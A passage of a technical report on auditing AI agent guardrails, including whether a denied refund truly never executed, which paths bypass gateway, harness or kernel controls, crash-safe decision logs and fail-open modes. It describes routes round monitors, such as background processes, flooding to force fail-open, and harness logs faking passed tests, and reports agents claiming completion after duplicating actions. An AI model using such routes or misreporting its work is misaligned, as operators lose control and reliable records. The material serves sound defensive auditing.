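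### Comparing the blocks with the model's side

An operator should first separate input blocks from output blocks. A block on the model's answer can't show that the input never reached the model, because the model had to process the input to produce the answer. Dashboards and error codes often mix the two. LangWatch returns the same error, `403 guardrail_blocked`, for a blocked request and for a blocked answer that wasn't streamed. On Azure, a blocked prompt produces an error with code 400, while a filtered answer normally arrives with a success code and a marker. But Microsoft's sample error for a blocked prompt includes the message "The response was filtered", so sorting records by message text would misclassify it as an output block.

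An evaluator can then compare the remaining input blocks with three records on the model's side: the request log, the number of tokens used (the pieces of text that models process and providers charge for), and the bill. If any of these shows that the main model processed a blocked input, the claim is false for that input. A missing charge is much weaker evidence. TrueFoundry cancels the model request when input validation fails so that the customer doesn't pay for it, but by then the model may have been working for several hundred milliseconds. A missing model charge on Bedrock is just as inconclusive, as the previous section explained.

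A zero cost in a gateway's records doesn't prove that the model was never called. When LangWatch blocks a finished answer, it records the attempt at zero cost in the customer's budget, even though the provider call took place and someone paid for it. The provider's invoice should include the charge, but an invoice usually combines many calls, so an auditor can't pick out this one.

An operator can find out what a missing charge means for a particular provider by starting a call, canceling it after a fraction of a second, and checking which of the three records show the call. If none do, those records can't rule out the problem in the timeline above.

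The operator can start by comparing totals. Suppose an application receives 10,000 requests in a day, each needing one model call, and a guardrail blocks 200 of them. The provider's log should show 9,800 calls to the main model. If it shows 9,830, the extra 30 may be retries of allowed requests or blocked inputs that got through. Even a count of exactly 9,800 doesn't prove that every block worked, because 40 blocked inputs could have reached the model while the application answered 40 allowed requests from a cache. The operator therefore has to match individual requests, using an identifier that the gateway and the provider both record, and then explain every model call that has no pass verdict. Comparing the exact content of the calls provides even stronger evidence.

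If the guardrail is a language model, its calls will appear in these records too. If it also shares a model and an account with the main agent, the operator will struggle to tell their tokens apart. Giving the guardrail its own access key solves this if the usage report breaks down the totals by key.

Token counts can also expose a blocked message that remained in the conversation history. Suppose the last successful turn used 2,000 input tokens and produced a 300-token answer. The user then sends a 900-token message, which the guardrail blocks, followed by a harmless 50-token message. The next call should use about 2,350 input tokens, plus a few for formatting. If the provider reports about 3,250, the application probably sent the blocked message along with the harmless one. The guardrail's log would still show one block and one pass, both correct for the messages it checked.

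## Checking that a denied action never executed

Suppose a customer-support agent proposes a €400 refund and the approval service denies it. The denial applies only to that tool call, so it doesn't prove an operator's later claim that the refund never happened. An earlier request for the same refund may still be on its way to the payment company. The agent may also try again with a slightly different request, or a background program it started earlier may send the refund by a route that the approval service doesn't check.

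The operator should first decide what counts as executing. *Cordon* (2026), which proposes database-style transactions for agents' tool calls, treats an external effect as committed once the system dispatches it to a service, user, network endpoint or API. By that definition, a refund request that reached Stripe has executed even if Stripe then rejects it. A firm that cares only about its money may prefer to count only refunds that Stripe paid. Both definitions are reasonable, but payment records can't show that no request went out.

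### How an effect can follow a denial

A control placed directly in front of a tool can usually stop the call it denies. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tested a guardrail on two benchmarks and found that none of the calls the guardrail stopped had executed. However, the number of stops is a poor indicator of attacks. On one of the benchmarks, the guardrail would stop a call in 72.6% of the episodes with an attack and in 76.2% of the harmless ones.

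In a sandbox, a tester can check that a refused request changed nothing by comparing fingerprints of the whole system's state before and after it. *AgentEval* (2026) reports a run in which an agent named the wrong party in a request, the sandbox refused it, and the two fingerprints matched. A live payment system changes constantly, so its fingerprints would differ even if the denied action never ran, and an auditor has to look for the specific effect that action would have had.

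The final state alone can't show that a denied action never executed, because later actions can overwrite its effects. *Deny Without Disabling* (2026) kept a ledger of every action in its tests, which also revealed attacks whose effects had been overwritten.

Sometimes the tool runs before the rejection, either because the guardrail runs in parallel with the agent or because the developer chose one that runs after the tool. In OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, an input tool guardrail runs before the tool and can skip the call, while an output tool guardrail runs afterward and can replace the result with a rejection message. According to OpenAI, developers choose either behaviour with the same option, `rejectContent`. A transcript could therefore contain a rejection message for a refund that the tool had already sent.

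Controls in the operating system have a similar problem. They work in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles programs' requests to open files, start processes and use the network. Tetragon's *Enforcement*, the manual for one such control, warns that killing a process doesn't always stop the operation in progress. If the process is killed while writing to a file, the data may still end up in the file. To prevent this, the control must also override the request, so that the kernel returns an error without carrying it out. A log entry showing that a process was killed is therefore weaker evidence that the action never executed than one showing that the request was refused.

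An agent usually keeps working after a denial. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) studied agents protected by AttriGuard, a guardrail against malicious instructions in outside text. In the runs where outside text conflicted with the user's request, AttriGuard blocked 13 unauthorized proposals, and in 12 of those runs the agent then did what the user had authorized. But a block could also switch off the check on the agent's next tool calls. Of 168 privileged calls in the protected runs, 18 ran without the ordinary check, all directly after such a block. Two of them had the unauthorized effect, and an auditor who checked only that the proposal was denied would miss them. This fault was found in the version tested and may not exist in others.

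### Which paths a control can check

Toyoda and colleagues built guardscope to measure how many of an agent's actions a control can check. They list 15 paths an action can take. Some stay inside the harness's process, while others go through a child process, a direct network connection, a tool server, a sub-agent or a scheduler that runs a job later.

For each path, a control can have one of three outcomes:

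- **Checked:** the action crosses an enforcement point, which allows or denies it.
- **Bypassed:** the action crosses no enforcement point, and nothing else blocks it.
- **Prevented:** something outside the policy blocks the whole channel, such as a firewall that stops all direct network traffic.

They then worked out the outcome on every path for eight placements of a control, counting "no control" as one of the eight. Some outcomes depend on how the operator has connected the system. The counts are:

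| Placement | Checked | Prevented | Depends on the set-up | Bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Gateway for tool calls over the web | 1 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| That gateway, with direct network traffic blocked | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| As above, with local tool servers also behind the gateway | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| The harness's own permission checks | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Harness permission checks plus a gateway | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
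| Policy engine inside the harness process | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Operating-system kernel | 13 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Gateways cover few paths, but they are the largest group among the products Toyoda and colleagues classified. An operator who adds a gateway to the harness's own checks gets more detail about some requests but covers no additional paths.

Five paths bypass every control placed outside the kernel: operations that the harness process performs directly, traffic through a local intermediary, jobs handed to a scheduler, background processes that keep running after the tool call ends, and requests that a tool server sends back to the harness. An operator without a kernel-level control has to close these paths or exclude them from the claim that a denied action never executed.

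The kernel can observe every tool's effects except those that stay in the harness's memory, which the harness can check itself. A larger weakness is that a kernel-level control has little information for deciding what to block. It can read a file path or a network address but not the content of a request, and it can't tell which tool or session an operation belongs to. It could block all contact between a program and Stripe, but it couldn't enforce a limit of €100 per refund.

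There is no proof that the list of fifteen paths is complete. Toyoda and colleagues derived it from existing harnesses, with two AI models proposing candidates and reviewing each other's lists.

### Comparing decisions with the kernel's record

To test these predictions, guardscope runs a set of 15 actions on a real system. These actions cover only four of the 15 paths: tool calls over the web, tool calls to a local server, operations that the harness performs directly, and direct network connections. The test replays the same actions each time, so no language model takes part.

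Before the measurement starts, the control has to refuse and log one action that its policy forbids, since a control that hadn't finished starting up would look as if the actions had bypassed it. The test then collects three records:

1. the harness's record of each attempted action
2. the control's record of each decision
3. a record of what the kernel did, from a separate sensor called Tracee that the tested control can't select or alter

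An identifier attached to each request links the attempt to the decision. Actions that bypass the control have no decision record, so guardscope identifies them in the kernel's record by their target, such as a file or address chosen before the test.

When the control reports a denial, guardscope looks for the trace that the action would have left in the kernel. If the trace is absent, guardscope confirms the denial. If the trace is present, the action ran anyway, and guardscope reports a failed denial regardless of the control's log. A missing trace counts as evidence because the test establishes beforehand what trace to look for and requires a health report from the sensor. Without the sensor, guardscope labels every result as self-reported and unverified.

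The measurements matched the predictions for the actions tested. Together, the harness checks and gateway checked all seven tool calls. The other eight actions, which wrote files, started processes, read credentials or opened network connections, took effect without any check.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) designed ActPlane, the kernel-level control, because controls on tool calls miss indirect actions, such as a command inside a script that the agent wrote earlier. ActPlane checked 7 of the 15 actions. It allowed six and denied one by killing a new process at launch. It missed all seven tool calls and one network message because it had no hook for them. A hook is a point in the kernel where a control can attach a check. Zheng and colleagues promise only that ActPlane checks every event that reaches a configured hook. The 13 paths in the table are therefore the most that a kernel-level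 control could check, and a real product may check far fewer.

Each set-up caught most of the actions the other missed. Harness checks and a gateway caught the seven tool calls, and ActPlane caught seven of the remaining eight actions. If the results can be added together, running both set-ups would have left one of the 15 actions unchecked, but Toyoda and colleagues didn't report testing that combination. ActPlane also failed to load on two of the three kernel versions they mention, so an operator who relies on it should repeat the check after every system update.

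Guardscope's results for 11 of the 15 paths come from analyzing the design rather than from measurement. "Checked" means only that an action reached an enforcement point, and the decision there may have been wrong. A single denial by ActPlane is weak evidence that its denials hold in general.

The kernel's record is also a poor way to confirm that a denied refund never executed. If the agent sends some permitted refunds, the kernel would record similar encrypted traffic to Stripe for those and for a denied refund that went through. The record also covers only one machine, and a sub-agent may run on another. As with any log that an agent can bypass, a clean record can't show that the refund was blocked, so the auditor has to check the payment system itself.

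### Testing one policy at four interception points

An operator may enforce the same policy at several points and assume that a denial means the same thing at each. Shaw (2026), in *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, tested this with Oathpost, a control system that Shaw also built. It can intercept a tool call in four places:

- a wrapper in the agent's own code
- a gateway in front of a tool server
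- a web proxy on the agent's network path
- a hook that a coding agent runs before each tool call

All four query the same policy decision point, so a difference between them would come from the code that forwards the query or acts on the result.

Shaw used differential testing, which means giving the same input to systems that should behave alike and comparing the results. The main set had 1,546 cases. A generator produced 1,360 of them, using inputs that software often handles inconsistently, such as huge numbers, unusual characters and alternative spellings of network addresses. For each case, the test recorded the interception point's request, the decision point's response, and whether a dummy tool behind the control ran. It also checked the audit log.

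In each full run, Shaw could make 1,865 comparisons between the wrapper and one of the other three points. The decisions, the verdict on every rule and the audit records agreed in all of them.

Five further cases, each containing an integer of at least 2^53 (about 9 quadrillion), exposed a fault in the hook. The hook couldn't convert the integer, so it treated the input as oversized and never queried the decision point. In a fail-closed session, it blocked the call but left no record of a decision. In a fail-open session, it returned no verdict and incremented a counter of missing evidence. Fail-open was the default, even for users whose policy was set to enforce. Shaw tested the fault without a real coding agent, whose own permission checks might still have stopped the call.

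An auditor who counts denials would miss this fault in both kinds of session, because neither produces a denial record. The missing-evidence counter would show it only in fail-open sessions.

The agreement covers only cases that an interception point could pass on in full. Of the 1,540 cases that the decision point could evaluate, the gateway could pass on 345, the proxy 1,173 and the hook 347. Most of the gap for the gateway and the hook came from how Shaw's test connected them, so the products may cover more. But an operator can create the same gap. If a policy lists permitted destinations and the gateway doesn't report where a call is going, Oathpost marks the rule "not applicable" and allows the call. Before relying on a rule, the operator should check that it can trigger at every point where it should apply.

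Shaw also broke the interception points on purpose. The tests flagged all 2,660 combinations of case and fault in which the fault could have made a difference. One fault removed the arguments from the request before it reached the decision point. In 97 of 217 cases with this fault, the decision stayed the same, and the missing arguments were detected only by comparing the request that arrived with the original. A decision record for a refund should therefore include the charge and amount that the approval service received. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether the service denied the refund that the agent proposed.

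The tests did worse on small changes to the source code of the interception points. They missed 73 of 149, although some of those 73 wouldn't have affected behaviour. One person built the system, the tests and the faults, so the results are weak evidence about other products. Other developers could still use the same method, and a firm with two or more interception points could start by sending the same forbidden request through each.

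### Following up one denied refund

Suppose the approval service denied the €400 refund at 14:00 on 20 March, and an auditor wants to know whether the customer received it anyway.

The auditor starts with the decision record, which identifies the original charge and should also show whether the service was enforcing its rules or only monitoring. The auditor then searches the agent's run, before and after 14:00, for other requests about the same charge. Earlier requests matter most because the approval service may have denied only a retry. For example, the agent may have sent the refund at 13:59, received no answer and tried again.

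Then the auditor needs Stripe's own list of refunds against that charge, whatever their status, from someone outside the team that runs the agent. The agent's account is not a substitute. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine models on tasks where a request could fail or time out, and graded them against a ledger of what had happened. Agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs where they had duplicated an action. Li counted duplicates even if the agent later reversed them, because "a refunded double charge was still charged". For the same reason, the auditor should read the full history of the charge, not just the final balance.

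#### How long to wait

If Stripe's list shows no refund at 14:01, the request sent at 13:59 may have failed or may still be in progress. Li proves that an agent that can only check whether an action has happened, and always retries when it finds nothing, will duplicate the action whenever the first request takes effect late enough. An auditor who concludes too early that nothing happened may also be mistaking a pending request for a failed one.

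A known upper limit on the delay solves the problem. Write *t* for the time of the last request that could have caused the refund, *Δ* for the longest time a request can take to execute, and *λ* for the longest time before an executed refund appears in the list. The list is reliable for that request from

*t* + *Δ* + *λ*

Suppose the last request went out at 13:59:30, requests can take up to two hours, and the list can lag by two minutes. The auditor should check the list after 16:01:30, counting from the last request rather than from the denial.

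Few services publish *Δ*. In Li's simulations, when every late request landed after 90 seconds, a rule that waited 60 seconds before checking led to exactly one execution in 43% of runs, and a rule that waited 120 seconds did so in 99%. When the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, even waiting an hour did so in only 84%. An auditor can wait a day more easily than an agent can. But without a published limit, if no refund has appeared after a day, a late one is unlikely but still possible.

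Stripe also holds a card refund as pending if the merchant's balance is too low to cover it, according to its *Refund and cancel payments*. Later payments normally release the refund automatically, but it fails if it is still pending after 45 days, according to Stripe's *Fix your pending refund*. A refund that started on 20 March could therefore be paid in early May without further action by the agent.

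A pending refund already appears in Stripe's records. Stripe's *Adds a field explaining why refunds are pending* (2025) introduced a field that shows whether Stripe is still processing the refund, the balance is too low, or the original payment hasn't settled. The rewritten claim about March refunds used each refund's status on 30 April, but a refund that started after 16 March could still be pending then. Checking the status after 15 May would avoid this.

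#### The same refund under another identifier

Searching Stripe's records for the denied request's own identifier isn't enough, because a retry can carry a different one. Payment systems prevent duplicates with idempotency keys, which are unique keys that senders attach to requests. If the same request arrives again with the same key, the system returns the first result without acting twice. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* tells developers to retry a lost request with the same key for up to 24 hours, then to stop and find out what happened. After that, the key may be gone from the system, and Stripe treats a later request with that key as new.

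Agents don't always reuse a valid key. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave models a valid key and an extra one after a timeout. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the extra one was called an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the extra one was called a "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models reused the valid key every time.

To check that a denied refund was never issued, the auditor should search by the original charge and add up all refunds against it, since several partial refunds could make up the denied amount. If the customer has other charges, the auditor should also check for refunds on those. A match isn't necessarily a violation, because a manager may have approved the refund after the first denial. Money returned through disputes or bank transfers has to be checked in separate records.

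The result depends on what the search finds once the waiting period is over:

| Refund found in Stripe's records | What follows |
|---|---|
| None | The denial held for refunds through Stripe, if the list is complete and the waiting period was long enough |
| Pending, with no approval | A request got past the denial; whether the customer will be paid is still open |
| Failed or canceled, with no approval | A request got past the denial, but the refund didn't go through |
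| Succeeded, with a separate approval before payment | The firm changed its decision, and the refund is not a violation |
| Succeeded, with no approval in a complete decision log | The claim that no denied refund was paid is false |

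## Keeping a log complete enough for silence to count

Several verdicts on the denied refund depended on a complete decision log. Logs are most likely to lose entries when something breaks, and checking a hash chain doesn't reveal the kind of loss a crash usually causes.

### Why a shortened chain still verifies

Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, writes the link between entries in a hash chain as

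*hᵢ* = SHA-256(*hᵢ₋₁* ‖ *eᵢ*)

where *eᵢ* is the *i*-th entry in a fixed format, *hᵢ* is its fingerprint, SHA-256 is a standard hash function, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data.

Suppose a log has 500 entries. A change to entry 250 would show at entry 251. But if a crash destroys entries 498 to 500, no surviving entry depends on them. The other 497 fingerprints are correct, and the entries are numbered 1 to 497 without a gap, as if the system had made only 497 decisions. Losing the newest entries like this is called truncation.

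The last entry is also the easiest to alter. *Bounded Loops* (2026) points out that no later entry contains the last entry's hash, so someone could change a run's final verdict from "failed" to "passed" and the chain would still be consistent.

If an outside party has saved a copy of a log's newest fingerprint, an auditor can use it to detect whether the end of the log was later cut off. The checking tool in Arslan's *Janus* (2026) accepts such a copy. Without it or a signed list of the log's contents, the tool cannot distinguish a truncated export from a log that was always shorter. A closing record that states how many records the session produced also helps, but a crash may prevent the system from writing one. A saved fingerprint protects only the entries that existed when it was saved. In Shaw's tests, signed checkpoints sometimes left the newest several hundred events uncovered.

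Neither safeguard can recover an entry that never reached the disk. To prevent that loss, the system has to write the entry at a different point in the process.

### Recording the decision before releasing it

If a control tells an agent to go ahead and the machine crashes before the control writes the record, the agent can have permission that the log doesn't show. A faster logging queue makes this less likely but can't rule it out. Beshane (2026) concludes in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* that no system can answer first and also guarantee that the evidence survives a crash. To guarantee that, a control has to write the record, wait until it is safely stored, and then answer.

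Operating systems usually hold new data in memory before moving it to disk, so "safe" needs a definition. Beshane's prototype returns a signed receipt with a field called `durable`, which is true only if the operating system has reported that the data reached storage. A caller could refuse to act on a receipt where the field is false.

Shaw tested the decision point of Oathpost, the control system from the previous section, which also records before it answers. If an agent proposes a €400 refund, the decision point works through these steps:

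1. It checks that its policy version matches the one in a separate policy engine.
2. It reads the agent's recent activity, such as how many calls the agent has made.
3. It looks up the refund tool and the target of the call.
4. It evaluates the policy with two engines, which must agree on every rule.
5. It checks delegated permissions, emergency stop switches, human approvals and the budget.
6. It adds the decision to the hash chain and commits it.
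7. It builds the answer and sends it.

Step 6 is a single database transaction. The decision point locks the customer's chain, checks that the event isn't already in it, computes the fingerprint, inserts the event and marks it as the newest. The commit finishes only after the database has flushed to disk its write-ahead log, which it uses to recover after a crash.

If the commit fails, the decision point returns error 503, "service unavailable", with no decision. Most failures in the earlier steps have the same result. The client library in the agent's code then applies its fail mode setting. It refuses the refund in closed mode, while in open mode it lets the refund run and writes a gap marker, a record that a call ran without a decision. Open is the default, so an operator who wants refunds to stop during an outage has to change the setting.

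### The five properties of a complete record

Shaw's definition of completeness compares the chain with the requests clients sent and the answers they received. Each request *r* carries a unique identifier, op(*r*), which the decision point copies into the event *e* that records its decision. The outcome out(*r*) is a decision, a refusal (error 503) or no answer. The decision the client received is told(*r*), and the recorded decision that takes effect is eff(*e*). *R* is the set of all requests, *C* is the chain, *D* is the set of decision events in *C*, and # counts the members of a set.

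| Property | In words | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Answer recorded | If a client received a decision, the chain holds it exactly once, with the same outcome | out(*r*) = decision(*e*) ⟹ #{*x* ∈ *C* : *x* = *e*} = 1, op(*e*) = op(*r*) and eff(*e*) = told(*r*) |
| Single record | No request has two decision records | For every *r* in *R*: #{*e* ∈ *D* : op(*e*) = op(*r*)} ≤ 1 |
| No phantom record | Every decision record belongs to a request that a client sent | For every *e* in *D* there is an *r* in *R* with op(*e*) = op(*r*) |
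| Chain intact | The numbering has no gaps and every fingerprint is correct | verify(*C*) = true |
| Fail mode honoured (enforcing role, closed) | A call runs only after a recorded ALLOW | ran(*r*) ⟹ out(*r*) = decision(*e*) and eff(*e*) = ALLOW |
| Fail mode honoured (observing role, open) | Every call that ran left a decision record or a gap marker | ran(*r*) ⟹ some *e* in *D* has op(*e*) = op(*r*), or gap(*r*) |

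An observing role is one whose policy violations the system records but doesn't block.

An auditor who has only the chain can check that it is intact and that no request appears twice. Checking the other three properties requires a client-side record, which few operators are likely to keep for this purpose. If a firm stores the event number from each answer outside the decision log, an auditor can later look up each number in the log.

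### What happened under thirteen kinds of fault

Shaw tested 14 conditions, including a control with no fault. In eight of them, Shaw stopped, killed or froze the database, cut its network connection in one of two ways, slowed it by one of two amounts, or filled the storage for evidence. In the other five, Shaw killed the decision point, or killed or froze either the policy engine or the store that holds the activity counters. Shaw ran each condition five times, for 75 seconds at 30 requests per second, with the fault active for about 20 seconds in most of them.

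Clients sent 155,946 requests across the 70 runs. They received 125,112 decisions and 29,166 refusals, and 1,668 requests got no answer. No returned decision was missing from the chain, none appeared twice, and every decision record matched a request. As the evidence storage filled up, for example, the decision point kept answering for a few seconds until space ran out, then refused every request until Shaw freed some.

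A result of zero would mean little if the checker couldn't detect a loss. Shaw therefore killed the database again with asynchronous commit switched on, a setting that lets the database report a commit before the data is on disk. The checker found seven decisions that clients had received but that were missing from the chain. Each of the five runs lost at least one decision, yet every chain still verified.

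This control also shows that doing the steps in the right order isn't enough. The decision point still committed before it answered, but one database setting had changed what "committed" meant. An auditor should ask for the history of that setting (`synchronous_commit` in PostgreSQL, the database Shaw used), since a chain can't show which value was in force.

Replication can also lose log entries. Arslan killed a primary log server and promoted its copy, which lacked one of the 40 writes the primary had acknowledged. The copy still passed verification with the original key. An operator who switches to a second server should therefore compare its log with the first server's before treating it as complete.

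When a log holds millions of entries, losing a few around a crash matters more if an attacker can cause the crash, because the attacker can then choose which entries disappear. The chance that the log would show a breach, *d*, could be close to 100% overall but low for that attacker's actions.

### Why the log lists decisions and not executions

The decision point can't commit a record at the same instant the client receives the answer, so a fault between the two leaves a record of a decision that the client never received. In Shaw's runs, 287 of the unanswered requests had a decision record, as did one request that the decision point had refused. Another 4,548 decisions, 3.6% of the total, arrived after the two-second deadline in Oathpost's client library.

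A fail-closed client wouldn't have run those calls, even though the chain holds an ALLOW for many of them. An auditor who counts every recorded ALLOW as a refund the agent paid will get a total that is too high, so the auditor needs the payment record to see which refunds went through.

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested how much that comparison matters by crashing an agent's software after an action had taken effect but before the software had recorded its completion. When the software looked up the result in the target system, it resolved all 100 cases. With the lookup disabled, it couldn't determine in any of them whether the action had happened, even though it still had its own durable record.

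Shaw also ran 17,810 calls through the real client library, killing the database, the decision point or the counter store in most of the runs. Every call that ran under a fail-closed enforcing role had a recorded ALLOW. But 65 calls by the observing role had both a decision record and a gap marker, because the client had timed out after two seconds and run the call, while the decision point still recorded a decision.

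That overlap could undermine a claim of prevention. Suppose an enforcing role uses the default open fail mode, and the decision point takes three seconds to deny a refund. The client would let the refund run after two seconds, and the chain would then gain a valid, durable DENY for a refund the agent had already sent. Shaw didn't test this case, but it follows from how the two parts behave. Before counting denials from such a role, an auditor should remove any whose identifier also appears on a gap marker, and check those calls with the payment company.

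Shaw's fault tests included no enforced denials. The enforcing role made only permitted calls, and the observing role's violations went through by design. The decision point commits every verdict in the same step, so it would probably have recorded denials just as reliably. But prevention claims depend on denials, and the tests provide no direct evidence about them. An operator could get that evidence by repeating the database crash with a stream of forbidden requests and checking both the chain and the tool.

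The results are also limited because all the components ran on one laptop, and Shaw killed processes but never cut the power. Shaw built both the system and the checker, and the control with asynchronous commit tested only whether the checker could find missing answers. With five runs per condition, a rare loss could easily have gone unseen. The tests also depend on every call reaching the decision point and on an honest operator, since a dishonest one could delete the newest events before a checkpoint covers them.

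### What it costs

In five repetitions with one customer, Oathpost sustained a median of 58.5 decisions per second, with a range of 19.4 to 63.9, while answering 99% of requests within half a second. The limit applies to each customer separately because each has a single chain, which accepts one event at a time. Adding an event locks the chain for about 13 milliseconds, which allows roughly 77 events per second. Four customers together completed about 3.1 times as many decisions as one.

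Waiting for the disk accounted for only about 2.5 of those 13 milliseconds. Asynchronous commit raised the median from 58.5 to 59.6 decisions per second, so an operator who changed the setting for speed would have given up the guarantee for a gain of about 2%. The round-trip time to the database mattered far more. When Shaw added 100 milliseconds to each round trip, the system delivered about one decision per second.

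Beshane found a much larger slowdown from waiting on the disk. Its prototype handled about 242 requests per second when it waited, compared with 27,193 when it kept records in memory first. The two results are compatible because Beshane's prototype does little besides write records, so waiting on the disk takes up most of its time, whereas database round trips and other processing take up most of Oathpost's locked period.

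Recording adds little delay compared with the time a language model takes. In Arslan's lending test, the model took a median of 1.2 to 1.4 seconds per application, and the recording system took about a tenth of a second. For most firms, the larger problem is probably downtime. Oathpost refused nearly every request during a database fault, so a fail-closed agent would stop working whenever its log was unavailable.

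### When to fail open with gap markers

Some operators make the opposite choice and let the agent continue when the log fails. According to Shaw, the widely used policy engine OPA buffers its decision logs in memory and drops the oldest events when the buffer is full. Shaw also describes a gateway for language models whose first audit queue lost data in production without warning. After losses like these, an auditor can't tell which periods are complete, so silence in the log during any period is only weak evidence that nothing happened.

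Gap markers show which calls have no recorded decision. Suppose an agent made 10,000 calls in March, and the records hold 9,960 decisions and 40 gap markers. The operator can't claim that the control checked every call, but the auditor knows which 40 to look up elsewhere. This works only if the software writes the marker before the call runs. Oathpost's client library flushes each marker to disk first, although Shaw didn't test what happens when the client crashes. The marker is also weaker evidence than a record from an independent writer, because it comes from software in the agent's own code.

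A marker written afterwards is less useful. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, requires an agent that resumes after a crash to insert an error record documenting the gap. An auditor then knows that actions may be missing, but not how many or which ones. *Compliance Receipts Profile* (Gomes Marques, 2026), another draft, defines a marker called `unsigned_gap` for periods when the component that signs records is down.

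Failing open makes sense when stopping the agent would do more harm than an unrecorded action. An agent that looks up opening hours can carry on without a log, and perhaps one that helps hospital staff find a protocol in an emergency can too. Refunds, deletions and external emails are better suited to failing closed, because they are hard to undo and the firm may later have to prove that one didn't happen. An operator can set the fail mode separately for each kind of role.

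An attacker may also be able to trigger the open fail mode. An Oathpost decision point handles at most 64 requests at once and answers any others with error 503, which a client treats like an outage. An agent influenced by an attacker could send a flood of harmless requests with a forbidden one among them. In the open fail mode, the forbidden call might run and leave only a gap marker as a record. A sudden cluster of markers is therefore worth investigating, even if the decision point never went down.

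Failing closed, or refusing to continue without evidence, can't stop an action that the software has already sent. The software in Xu's study saved part of its evidence after sending the action. When Xu made those writes fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved in the software's records, although many may already have taken effect. To prevent an unrecorded action, the software has to require the record before it sends anything.

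### IETF drafts that require a record before the action

Sharif's draft would make this order part of a common log format. The first version, from March 2026, didn't say when an agent had to write a record. The August revision explains that a log could therefore follow the format without providing evidence that a policy check had stopped anything. It adds a mandatory field, `record_phase`, showing whether the software wrote the record before, during or after the action.

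The draft now requires a record of a denied decision to carry the value "pre_execution", because a denial logged only afterwards "provides no evidence that the denial was enforced". For systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, it also requires a record before any action that moves money or changes something outside the agent. A second record then gives the result, so an auditor can see both the permission and what followed.

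The field is only a statement by whoever wrote the record. A format checker can confirm that every denial is marked "pre_execution", but a logger could, through a fault or by design, put that value on a record it wrote an hour later. For deployments with stronger identity checks, the draft recommends timestamps from an outside authority, which would make backdating harder. It also requires the software to write the record first but does not require it to be on disk, so a system with asynchronous commit might still comply.

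*Signed Decision Records for Agent Authorization* (B, 2026) proposes recording the decision instead of the action, since an action that never happens produces no record. This also records permissions that expired or were never used. An IETF draft on declaring an agent's intent requires the agent to state what it is about to do, and the system to log that statement before the action runs. A later revision pairs the statement with an entry for the outcome, including denials.

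These are all individual proposals, and the IETF hasn't adopted any of them as a standard. They also disagree about how to handle failures. Shaw notes that one draft says hooks that only observe an agent should generally fail open. A supplier that claims to follow "the IETF audit format" should therefore name the draft and revision, and say what its agent does when it can't write the record.

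## Comparing the operator's log with an independent record

Shaw's crash tests assumed an honest operator and software that records whatever it handles. Either assumption can be wrong, and a false log can be just as durable as a true one. In *Hearsay*, Dai and colleagues tested three ways to expose a false log, and only a second log kept outside the harness worked reliably. The other two were the harness's own hash chain and a careful reader.

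### What harnesses leave out and add

None of the sixteen agent frameworks in the audit mentioned earlier keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the harness. Three keep an append-only log, but the harness writes it, and in one case the harness also computes the log's checksum. The other thirteen keep no such log. A language model did the audit by reading source code and quoting the file and line for each verdict, and a model from a second vendor agreed with 15 of the 16 verdicts.

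*Auditable Agents* grades the integrity of records on a scale from no protection up to digital signatures. *Hearsay* grades them by who wrote them. On that scale, a hash chain that the harness computes over its own log is only one level above the lowest, and the next level requires a second writer. Buyers of recording tools have reason to ask whether a tool provides one. The manual for one such tool, *NovaFabric* (2026), acknowledges that without an outside anchor its ledger proves "internal consistency, not independent witness".

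The harness mentioned earlier was aider, a coding tool that the researchers had modified. It passed its own hash-chain check in all 28 runs with a false log. In 14 of those runs it left the model's reply out of the log, and in the other 14 it added a claim the model never made, that every test had passed.

Another harness, SWE-agent, omitted tool calls from its log even when unmodified. In 19 of 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the log lacked calls the model had proposed, 37 of 412 in total. SWE-agent accepts one tool call per turn. When the model proposed several at once, or used an argument that SWE-agent doesn't accept, the harness refused the reply and requested another, but logged neither the reply nor the refusal. A prevention claim needs these entries, because without them an auditor can't tell from the log that the model proposed the calls and the harness refused them.

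Most logs were better than this. Among 365 unaltered logs, the researchers found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent.

A log can also accidentally include actions the agent never took. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) examined public records of agents handling airline customers in a benchmark. To grade a run, the benchmark replayed the correct actions through the same software the agent had used, which added them to the agent's record. The grader's actions appeared in 68% of 2,334 records. In 58 records, the agent had made no tool calls, but the complete correct sequence appeared. Liu found this by comparing the records with raw logs of the agents' calls.

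Zhao's proofs assume that nobody records an action that didn't happen. These records break that assumption, so an auditor who finds a forbidden action in an operator's log should confirm it in an independent record before concluding that a control failed.

### How well readers spot a false log

Dai and colleagues ran five coding harnesses on fourteen programming tasks. They then copied 115 of the logs and removed, changed or added one entry in each copy. Three language models and twenty volunteers judged the logs one at a time, without seeing the other version.

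| Reader | Altered logs flagged | Unaltered logs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Human panel, majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but it also wrongly flagged about two in five good logs. Claude had the best result at a low false-alarm rate, but its approval is still weak evidence, because if 10% of logs are false, a log that Claude passes has about a 5.7% chance of being false. Crude tampering might be easier to spot, since the researchers had refined their alterations until Claude could barely tell which of two copies was altered.

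Missing entries were especially hard to detect. When asked directly whether aider's logs were faithful, Claude flagged 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply as unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek did worse, flagging 8 of the 14 incomplete logs and 11 of 14 faithful ones.

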